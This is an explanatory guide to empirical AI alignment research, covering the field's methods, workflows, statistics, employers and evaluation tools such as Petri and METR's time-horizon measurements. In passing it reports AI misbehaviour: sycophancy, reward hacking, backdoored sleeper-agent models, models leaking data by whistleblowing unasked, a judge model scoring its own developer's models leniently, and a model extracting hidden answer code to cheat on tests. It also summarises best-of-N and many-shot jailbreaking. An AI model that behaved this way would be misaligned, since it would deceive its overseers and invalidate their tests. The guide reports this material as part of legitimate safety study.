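# Entering empirical AI alignment research: what the work involves and what backgrounds people bring to it

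## What empirical alignment research is and who does it

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models to learn when those models act against their developers' intentions and how to prevent it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Somewhere between several hundred and about a thousand people do this work, depending on who is counted, and most of the organisations that hire for it are less than ten years old.

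*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) defines alignment as making sure that an AI system's actions remain consistent with human goals, values and intentions. Flattery is an everyday alignment failure. For example, a chatbot that gives the correct year for the battle of Waterloo (1815) when asked neutrally might agree with a user who says it took place in 1812. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, call this behaviour sycophancy. In an October 2023 paper, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they showed that AI assistants frequently give inaccurate answers that appeal to users, and their analysis suggested that human feedback during training contributes to this. The developers wanted helpful answers but measured helpfulness by what people liked.

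"AI safety" is a wider term than "alignment" because it also covers misuse, where the model does what a malicious user asks. Employers and surveys often use the wider term, which matters when counting the people who work on alignment.

### Empirical and theoretical work

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most technical safety research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical teams work directly with current models, and their daily work is largely programming. Researchers at the theoretical end reason about systems that do not yet exist. They try to state properties that a safe system should have, then look for algorithms with those properties or ways to check whether a system has them. Many spend much of their time proving theorems.

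Experimenters can find out within days whether an idea works on today's models, but later models may differ in ways that matter. Theorists can address those later systems directly, but they have nothing to test their arguments on. Researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will help, and 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that some colleagues will probably think their work is useless whichever approach they choose.

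Theoretical and empirical work mix when experimenters take up a theorist's question. In a largely conceptual report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a model to report what it knows when its human overseers cannot check the answer. Other researchers then looked for such knowledge inside real language models. By June 2025 Anthropic had published an algorithm for drawing skills out of a model without human-labelled answers, and in March 2026 its researchers stress-tested techniques of this kind on datasets meant to capture more realistic difficulties. Theory and experiment also mix within teams. 80,000 Hours notes that the people who lead empirical projects program less than those who carry them out and need more theoretical understanding.

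### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1 and about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5. An algorithm computes the gradient of the penalty, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the penalty. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process. The resulting model continues text plausibly but is not yet an assistant. It may well answer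 a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand conversations in which an assistant answers well. The training procedure can stay the same. Because the dataset is smaller, outsiders can afford to fine-tune a small model on rented hardware.

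Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then serves as the grader. For programming tasks, the grader can be a set of automatic tests.

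Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and many alignment failures begin where the two differ. If raters prefer agreement, training makes the model more likely to agree. If a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, training makes the model more likely to write such programs, which researchers call reward hacking. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says developers also increasingly look for gains in ability from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training.

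### Experiments, evaluations and tests of mitigations

In an experiment on a model, researchers change one thing, such as the training data or the wording of a prompt, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret and found that later safety training did not remove the deception.

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. It has tasks and a scoring rule. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to build test situations for other models.

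A mitigation is a change to training, prompting or deployment meant to reduce a failure, and researchers test it by checking whether the failure becomes rarer. One odd-sounding mitigation that seems to work is inoculation prompting. Researchers train a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, but add prompts that ask for the cheating, and the model does not pick up the habit. Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

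A single project often includes all of these activities. MAIA's *Week 8*, the closing session of an introductory course at MIT, divides an empirical project into exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation. Distillation means turning results into something others can use.

### What access to a model permits

How far a researcher can take this work depends on which parts of the model they can access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The flattery example can illustrate them.

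A researcher with black-box access sends requests to a model and reads its outputs. She can ask it five hundred factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes. The resulting rate applies only to the wordings she tried. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. A developer can also provide the model's written-out reasoning or a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

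Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. If the researcher can read the probability of each token, she may see the probability of the correct answer fall from 0.95 to 0.60 when the user voices a wrong opinion. She would usually miss this shift if she sampled only one answer. If she can also fine-tune the model, she can train it on examples of polite disagreement and repeat the test.

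White-box access also gives her the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), the gradients, and the freedom to define a new training penalty. She can search for an internal pattern that accompanies the user's opinion, suppress it, and see whether the flips stop. This comes closer to explaining the behaviour than any count of outputs does.

Companies have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Outsiders can use token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and notes from a successful attack on a safeguard would help a criminal. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements can probably contain these risks, though they concede that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. For now, third-party evaluations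 typically rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Researchers can get around the problem by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware then has white-box access without asking permission. But a result on an open-weight model may not hold for a closed model that millions of people use.

### Who employs the researchers

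Several kinds of organisation employ alignment researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 labs to collect safety papers, and the list includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta as well as small nonprofits, university centres and a British government institute.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the models and the computing power, and all employ alignment researchers, who can study a model before release and alter it in ways no outsider could. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers reported a test of whether their pre-release audits could catch models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company. Researchers normally have this access only to their own employer's models, although Anthropic and OpenAI did assess each other's in 2025. Independence is the harder problem. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human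 Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that some researchers inside the large companies think commercial pressure outweighs safety there, and that a number have left in protest. Newer private laboratories are also hiring. Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 of them over two years, but only slightly more than half had published any code, so outsiders can judge little of what they do.

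Independent nonprofits choose their own questions and can publish unwelcome answers. METR evaluates what frontier models can do, and Redwood Research works on control, meaning ways to stop a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. New groups keep appearing. Two former Google researchers raised $6.5 million for Sampura Research, which plans a combined human and AI "judge" to help companies keep their models from going rogue. But these groups do not set the terms of their access to models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had about a week or less. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot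 design new tests or repeat failed ones.

As that case shows, being part of a government does not guarantee better terms. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can offer companies security expertise that a small nonprofit cannot, but the American arrangements depend on the companies' consent. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for early access and evaluation, which is voluntary for developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a June 2026 draft law that would give the American centre $100 million a year and require regular outside audits of frontier developers, though the bill may not pass.

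University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, have more freedom over their time and topics than anyone else. Few could afford to train a frontier model, so they tend to work on open-weight models or use models through paid interfaces open to any customer. 80,000 Hours points out that much relevant academic work, such as research on interpretability or on inputs designed to fool a model, isn't labeled as safety research.

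Some people work without a permanent employer, on a grant or a fellowship (a funded, time-limited placement under a mentor). The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, for example, runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI's staff and credits for using its models, but no access to the company's internal systems. Fellows therefore have roughly the same access to OpenAI's models as its customers. Thinking Machines Lab, one of the new private laboratories, has slightly narrowed the gap in access between outside researchers and laboratory staff with Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models.

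Access and money together limit demanding work to a few organisations. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) claims that, outside a handful of frontier companies and academic groups, few organisations can do difficult alignment and evaluation work at production speed. The paper explores consulting firms as a new source of staff, so its case depends on there being a shortage, but the access terms described above support its claim.

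### How many people do this work

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. In the most detailed later count, from September 2025, technical AI safety had about 620 full-time equivalents across 68 active organisations. The compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated each one's technical staff. Only about a dozen active posts were in clearly theoretical categories, so the total covers mostly empirical work, though on AI safety in general rather than alignment alone.

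The figure may be too high because the list counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and includes programmes that train or house researchers. It may also be too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the method overlooks everyone who does safety research at an organisation not labelled as a safety organisation.

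The largest uncertainty is how many people work on safety at the companies. The September 2025 list has 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a higher count from early 2026, when the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Glass.ai counted generously, including security work, temporary fellows and people who take part in schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the numbers were too low, but declined to supply their own. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the total to roughly 900, but that figure would mix two definitions and be no more reliable than either count.

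Publications have grown much faster than either count of people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the conferences it covers accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent of all papers accepted that year. That is a lot for some 600 people to produce in a year, which supports the objection that much of the research happens outside the organisations on the list. The field is still small compared with the industry it studies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate of around 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies.

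## Running an experiment on an existing model

Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts or describe how they spend their days, so the best evidence on both is the advice supervisors write for newcomers. The fullest example is Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). Perez works at Anthropic and mentors fellows in MATS, a large AI safety fellowship programme. He divides a project into an exploratory phase, an execution phase that takes up most of the time, and a writing phase. His guide is one experienced supervisor's opinion, and he doesn't compare researchers who work this way with those who don't.

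A hypothetical project on flattery can show how the phases fit together. A researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and whether she can make that happen less often.

### Starting with the cheapest test

In the exploratory phase she talks to colleagues about which problems matter, skims earlier papers, and tries ideas that take a day or less. Perez suggests starting in an ordinary chat window. She asks factual questions, tells the chatbot that its correct answers are wrong, and reads its replies. He recommends sending 10 to 100 messages to various models and revising the prompt in response to their mistakes. Ten messages can mislead her, because a chatbot that abandons a correct answer in 20% of cases will still keep its answers through ten objections in a row about one time in ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With 20 objections, the chance that she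 never sees it change an answer falls to about 1%.

Once she has seen the behaviour, she looks for a way to fix it. Perez recommends trying methods in a set order and skipping one only for a very strong reason. She starts with an instruction that tells the chatbot to keep its answer unless the user gives a reason to change it. If that isn't enough, she writes one to ten exchanges in which an assistant politely stands by a correct answer, and adds them to the prompt. After that, she can look for a larger set of labelled examples and include as many as will fit. None of these steps changes the model's weights, and she can see the effect of each revision within minutes.

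The next method is best-of-N sampling. The chatbot writes N answers to the same message, and a classifier, often a second language model with instructions for judging, picks the best one. Perez considers an N of 8 all right and 100 great. If each answer is good with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With *q* = 0.2 and N = 8, that is 83%, but the user benefits only if the classifier picks a good answer.

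Fine-tuning comes after that because it takes more preparation, and a poor choice of settings can make a good idea look bad. The researcher has to collect training examples and choose several settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Perez recommends comparing the model's penalty on unseen examples with the penalty for guessing. With two possible answers, guessing gives a penalty of about 0.7, so a model that does no better hasn't learned the task.

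In Perez's order, reinforcement learning is the last resort because its runs take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code. Best-of-N sampling also lets the researcher preview the result, since the answers that a grader scores highest among 100 samples resemble the ones that reinforcement learning would make more common. If the chatbot refuses to admit any mistake in the top-scoring answers, she learns without training a model that the grader rewards the wrong thing.

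Perez takes the principle behind this order from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who advised colleagues to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Steinhardt's 2018 essay, "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", is still recommended reading on MAIA's course. In it, he asks which part of a project to attempt first when every part has to succeed. Many people begin with the easy parts, then find that the hard one can't be done and have to throw the earlier work away.

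Steinhardt gives an example with made-up numbers. An easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Starting with the easy task saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, because the researcher can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Starting with the hard task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should go first. But this assumes that she discovers a failure only at the end of a task. If she could discover it at any moment, she should start with the task that has the higher failure rate, −ln(*p*)/*t*, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the time required. The rate is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first. Steinhardt doesn't expect researchers to estimate such numbers precisely, but he wants them to ask how much they will learn per hour,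 which is different from how difficult a task feels.

Perez thinks this advice is even more useful with language models, because researchers can sometimes use a single message to answer a question that would otherwise need a large training run. He estimates that carefully using quick tests can yield at least ten times as much information per hour. These tests are more limited when the question is about training itself. A researcher who wants to know what a model learns from a thousand examples of flattery can put twenty of them in a prompt and get a hint, but the model may respond differently once training has changed its weights.

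### Overnight runs and weekly meetings

In the execution phase, the researcher turns her chat-window test into a program that asks the chatbot hundreds of questions, objects to each correct answer, and records whether the chatbot changes its answer. She starts the run in the evening, looks at the results in the morning, and spends the day deciding what to try next and writing the code for that night's run. Perez advises keeping frequent runs under about 16 hours because longer ones break this cycle. To shorten a run, the researcher can use a smaller model, a shorter prompt or fewer test questions.

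She can't read every transcript each morning, so she needs an automatic measure, such as a count of changed answers or a classifier that labels the replies. Perez warns against reading much into the exact token probabilities of a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's first choice is meaningful, but a probability of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer is right 80% of the time. She should still read some transcripts, since a classifier may count "You could be right, but I believe it was 1815" as giving in.

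How a researcher plots her results can matter as much as how she measures them. Perez was involved in a project on best-of-N jailbreaking, which means trying many variations of a forbidden request until one gets past a model's safeguards. The team found a regular trend only after plotting the negative logarithm of the success rate against computing power, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law, *y* = *ax*⁻ᵇ, becomes a straight line on such a plot because log *y* = log *a* − *b* log *x*. A researcher can extend that line to estimate what an attacker with ten times the budget would achieve, though the trend may not hold that far.

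Perez asks the people he supervises to post an update after each full day of work, covering what they did, what they plan to do and what is holding them up. He also meets them weekly, and the researcher brings slides with her plots, followed by a ranked list of next steps. He asks for the list because a supervisor with several projects finds it easier to rank proposals than to invent them, and the person running the experiments knows the details best. He thinks a strong collaborator has more results than an hour-long meeting can cover. Written updates have to be complete, because he may not be able to interpret a result if one or two details are missing, and it could be another 12 hours before he sees the correction. A fellow who had worked with him commented that his collaborators tend to ask for too few extra meetings.

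In 2025 Perez returned to the subject with John Hughes, a former MATS fellow, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. They distinguish two ways of working. In "de-risk mode" the researcher tries to answer the most pressing question with as little code as possible, usually in a notebook, a document that lets her run code in short pieces. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of about 50 lines. This attack fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests.

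When an idea holds up and the project grows, the team switches to "extended project mode". They move the code out of notebooks, test it and review one another's changes. Notebooks are prone to errors because a researcher can run pieces of code out of order and get a result she can't reproduce. Hughes and Perez report that code review has caught many bugs in their projects, and that a single bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of runs. They also suggest questions to ask before any experiment, including what result the researcher expects, whether learning it would be useful, and whether she is changing too many things at once.

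Their account agrees with the 2024 guide on most points, but this is weak confirmation because Perez co-wrote the guide. Other researchers provide better support. One who commented on the post recommended almost the same order of methods, with prompting first, then supervised training, then reinforcement learning. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a researcher at Timaeus, a small research organisation, likewise advises newcomers to look for quick, low-effort ways to rule out bad ideas. He also keeps a log detailed enough to make sense of a plot months later, and says he needs it about once a week. But he had read Perez's advice and recommends it, so the agreement may partly come from that advice.

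### What 300 prompts can establish

To shorten a run, Perez suggests cutting the test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. He considers 1,000 fairly safe and wouldn't go lower than 300 if he wanted a clean trend. A smaller test set gives a less precise answer.

Suppose the chatbot gives way on 60 of 300 prompts, or 20%. Another 300 prompts would have produced a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of prompts. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times and added and subtracted this margin each time, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. The margin for the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

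| Test, with rates near 20% | 95% margin | What it can and can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 300 | 4.5 points | The behaviour is common, but the true rate could be 16% or 24% |
| One group of 1,000 | 2.5 points | The rate is close to one in five, but could be 18% or 22% |
| Two groups of 300 | 6.4 points | A fall of 10 points stands out, but a fall of 5 does not |
| Two groups of 1,000 | 3.5 points | A fall of 5 points stands out, but a fall of 2 does not |

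For a first look, 300 prompts are enough, because the problem deserves attention whether the rate is 16% or 24%. Judging whether her instruction helps takes more prompts. If she adds it, tests another 300 prompts and sees the rate fall to 15%, the 5-point improvement has a margin of error of about 6 points. The instruction may have helped, or she may have drawn an easier set of prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the same result would have a margin of 3.3 points, enough to conclude that the rate fell by somewhere between 2 and 8 points.

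She can plan for this by calculating how many prompts she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 20% to 15%, she needs about 900 in each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out calculations of this kind for researchers with some training in statistics. She can often use fewer prompts by testing the chatbot on the same ones with and without the instruction. Suppose that, out of 300 prompts, 20 make it give way only without the instruction and 5 only with it. The net improvement is still 5 points, but the margin of error is now only about 3.2 points, because the difficulty of the questions no longer varies between the two conditions.

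Her choice of prompts can also make the test weaker than it looks. If her 1,000 prompts are 100 questions in ten wordings each, the answers to different wordings of the same question will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between wordings, the 1,000 prompts are only as informative as about 270 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 4.8. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post also warns against taking the first 300 items of an unshuffled dataset, since they may all concern one subject.

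*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula usually gives margins that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if the chatbot never gives way in 20 tries, the formula puts the margin at zero, as though the researcher had proved that it never would. But a chatbot that gives way 14% of the time would still hold firm in all 20 tries in about one such test in twenty.

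Fast iteration also carries the risk that a researcher who tries enough remedies will eventually find one that seems to work. Perez observes that the fifth or the twentieth idea on a list may be the first to succeed. But if a researcher tests 20 useless instructions at the 95% confidence level, the chance that at least one appears to make a difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). She can guard against this by retesting any instruction that passes on fresh prompts, which takes one more night.

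Many researchers skip such precautions. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks included any statistical test. It adds that when AI developers publish error bars, they nearly always show one standard error. For 300 prompts and a rate of 20%, one standard error is 2.3 points, and a bar extending that far on either side would contain the true rate only about two times in three. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing evaluation results and reanalyses one public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

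### Writing up the results

Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, and longer for a first one. Much of this time goes into extra experiments, because a researcher who tries to state her claim exactly will often find that she hasn't yet shown it. In the flattery project, she might write that her instruction "makes the chatbot more accurate" and then realise that she has only tested cases where the user was wrong. An instruction that made the chatbot ignore every objection would have scored perfectly on those cases. So she runs a second test with users who correct real mistakes, and may find that the chatbot now rejects good corrections too.

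Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), also recommends writing early. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which draws on more than 20 papers he had supervised, he suggests starting a month before a conference deadline. He has often heard people say they didn't understand their project until they wrote it up. He also warns against planning the whole project around getting into a conference, because researchers then choose questions that look good and evidence that reviewers will like.

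### The qualities Perez looks for

Perez has put rough weights on the qualities of his strong collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly accounts for 70% (45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work). Driving the project's direction accounts for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for 5%.

By speed he means that a collaborator can tell him whether a well-defined idea worked the day after they settle on it. The 25 points for making things work go to people who can find out why a method fails and fix it. He splits the 20% for direction evenly between everyday decisions, such as which measure to use, and larger ones about which questions are worth studying.

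These are one supervisor's weights for highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability. Perez says they would vary with a person's role, and that he puts more weight on execution for junior collaborators because he often sets the direction himself. Someone working alone would have to supply that direction, so the 20% doesn't measure how much it matters to a project. Perez thinks most people can do well on these criteria after 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. He says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into his own research, and that after five years he had only recently met some of the other criteria. He offers no data on how well these qualities predict good research.

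Interpretability researchers may want to work even faster. Commenting on Hughes and Perez's post, Nanda said that the gap between experiments in his field is often a few minutes or seconds, and that almost an entire project can stay in de-risk mode.

### The dispute over speed

A supervisor who gives 45% of the weight to implementation speed will tend to reward questions that one night's run can answer, such as whether a chatbot gives way to an objection. It may matter more whether the habit would survive months of further training, but answering that takes longer. A reader of Perez's guide raised a related problem, the "swamp", which is the computer scientist Michael Bernstein's term for the point at which a project depends on a technique that nobody can get to work. The reader suggested trying as many ideas as possible until one succeeds. Perez agreed that speed helps, but replied that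 researchers on language models should rarely be in a swamp, because the field moves so fast that easier problems are usually available elsewhere. That is sensible advice for one person choosing a project, but if everyone followed it, work on the hard problems would be delayed.

Hurried researchers may also neglect their controls. In *My Research Process* (2025), the second post in his series, Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often rejects a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that the authors never tested. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, similarly criticises evaluations that lack the statistics to support their conclusions. Neither source shows that speed is to blame. Slow researchers can leave out controls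 too, and many fields had weak statistics long before experiments could run overnight.

Those who defend speed reply that quick early tests save effort for careful later ones. A researcher who spends two months building a flawless test of a bad idea has two months less for a good one. Hughes and Perez's two modes are meant to work this way, and Nanda is more explicit about how the standards change. He divides a project into choosing a problem, exploration, understanding and distillation. During exploration, a researcher may study a single prompt in depth and hold some false beliefs for a while, provided she keeps trying to disprove them. To reach understanding, she has to test specific hypotheses against their rivals, preferably with numbers, and draw any individual cases she relies on from a random sample. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a clear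 hypothesis while they are still exploring.

This reply works only if people do slow down when the standard changes, and Nanda recognises that they may not. Haste can introduce bugs that waste more time than it saved, and, in his words, insufficient scepticism "just feels like doing research". He advises researchers to set aside regular time for reflection and to try choosing better experiments before working harder. The Timaeus researcher is more relaxed about mistakes. He accepts that anyone who works 10% faster will make more of them, and jokes that they will learn 10% faster too. That seems reasonable for bugs that stop a program, but nobody can learn from a bug that quietly produces a plausible number until someone finds it.

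Steinhardt also wants to fail early, but he is stricter about what counts as a failure. Someone who tries one version of an approach may have tested only a thousandth of the possible versions. When a version fails, Steinhardt therefore looks for a reason that would rule out many others. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, though he'd had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. He credits his method with raising his output from very little in over a year to one project every four months, though he says other changes helped.

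The difference affects what our researcher does when her instruction to the chatbot fails. If she follows Perez's order, she adds examples to the prompt and then tries best-of-N sampling. Steinhardt would want her to find out why the instruction failed. She might ask the same questions several times without objecting and find that the chatbot gives way mainly on questions where its answers already vary. In that case, it may lack the knowledge to answer those questions reliably, which telling it to stand firm would not fix. This test takes an afternoon and could save her weeks of fine-tuning, so it also satisfies Perez's demand for speed.

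None of this guarantees that the question is worth asking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a check he adopted later. He starts from something that would help advanced AI go well, such as making models believe they are not being tested, and then looks for a task on today's models that can stand in for it. If his work doesn't improve performance on that task, he has reason to doubt that it is useful. The researcher studying flattery could similarly ask whether her instruction helps people reach correct answers, and not only whether the chatbot changes its mind less often. Choosing the task still takes judgement, which a reader of Perez's guide suggested is becoming the hard part of the work now that anyone with an AI agent can run many experiments quickly.

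## Building evaluations, studying failures and testing mitigations

Researchers often start from a concern much vaguer than a chatbot that abandons correct answers. They may worry that models will deceive the people they work for, or act on their own judgement unasked, and they have to turn that worry into something they can count. Fellows have carried out several of the best-known studies of this kind. Anthropic gives its fellows four months for a project. They choose from ideas pitched by mentors, then shape the project with the mentor's help. The write-ups generally show who was a fellow and who was an adviser, but not who wrote the code or thought of a particular control.

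### Turning a worry into a measurement

Petri is a good example because its developers had to spell out each step for other users. They built it within MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how they used it to study whistleblowing, which they defined as disclosing perceived wrongdoing by an organisation without being asked to. While running other scenarios, they had noticed models trying to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. A model that does this could leak private information about innocent people, because it often sees only part of the situation and misunderstands what it sees.

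Next, the researchers needed tasks, which a Petri user sets by writing a "seed instruction", a brief in plain English. An AI model called the auditor then simulates the environment of the model being tested, called the target. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents files and emails, and makes up the results when the target uses a tool. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. In the whistleblowing scenarios, the target had a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the evidence of wrongdoing was deep in the files. The researchers gave the target ordinary goals, such as protecting shareholders' interests, because telling it to ensure that the company obeyed the law would have tested whether it followed orders.

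The auditor still sometimes spoiled the test. When a target mentioned its concerns and waited for instructions, the auditor might ask, "Are there any authorities that should know?" If the target then contacted the authorities, it was following the auditor's suggestion. Early versions of the auditor also pressured targets into misbehaving or gave up after one refusal. The researchers found problems like these by reading transcripts, and rewrote the auditor's instructions many times.

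A second model, the judge, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researchers counted a run as whistleblowing only if the judge scored it 9 or 10. They also had the judge collect quotations from the transcript before summarising it, which led it to invent fewer details. Some judges went against their instructions and marked transcripts as misaligned because of other notable features. Adding categories such as "disappointing behavior" let the judges record those features separately.

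A rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they were acting on their own than when they were assisting a user, and more often when the company's leaders were involved. Adding a dramatic line to the files, such as a warning that the regulator must not find out, made a measurable difference only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a harmless version of the scenario, the company was pouring clean water into the ocean. The files explicitly described this as safe but also contained messages about keeping it quiet. Models reported the company less often in this version, but some still did. At least some of the time, they seem to have been responding to signs of a cover-up rather than to actual wrongdoing. Without this comparison, the researchers might have credited the models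 with more moral judgement than they showed.

The developers then ran a broader trial with 111 seed instructions and 14 target models. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the absolute scores, since many of the scenarios weren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. A deception score of 0.1 means little by itself, but a model that scores twice as high as another on the same scenarios deserves a closer look.

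### Checking the scorer

An automatic judge can be wrong in a consistent direction. Anthropic found that when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low. GPT-5 gave itself and two other OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, though its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs. Using several judges helps with this kind of bias, but they may all miss the same problems. Anthropic therefore advises users to calibrate the judge against a small set of transcripts that people have read.

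The researcher with the flattery project could do this in an afternoon. Suppose she reads 100 transcripts without looking at the judge's labels and decides that the chatbot gave way in 20. The judge flags 14 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. It agrees with her on 90 transcripts, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with her on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Here *c* is 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 ≈ 0.69, so kappa is about 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

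The judge's errors mislead her more when she tests a remedy. The judge catches 70% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. When the true rate is 20%, these errors nearly cancel out, and the judge reports 18%. If an instruction then cuts the true rate to 2%, the judge will report about 6%, and most of those will be false alarms. She would conclude that the instruction had removed two-thirds of the problem when it had removed nine-tenths.

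### How the treatment of cheating changed METR's result

Even with a perfect judge, somebody has to decide what counts as success. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It does this by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

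*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the fall. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

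| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

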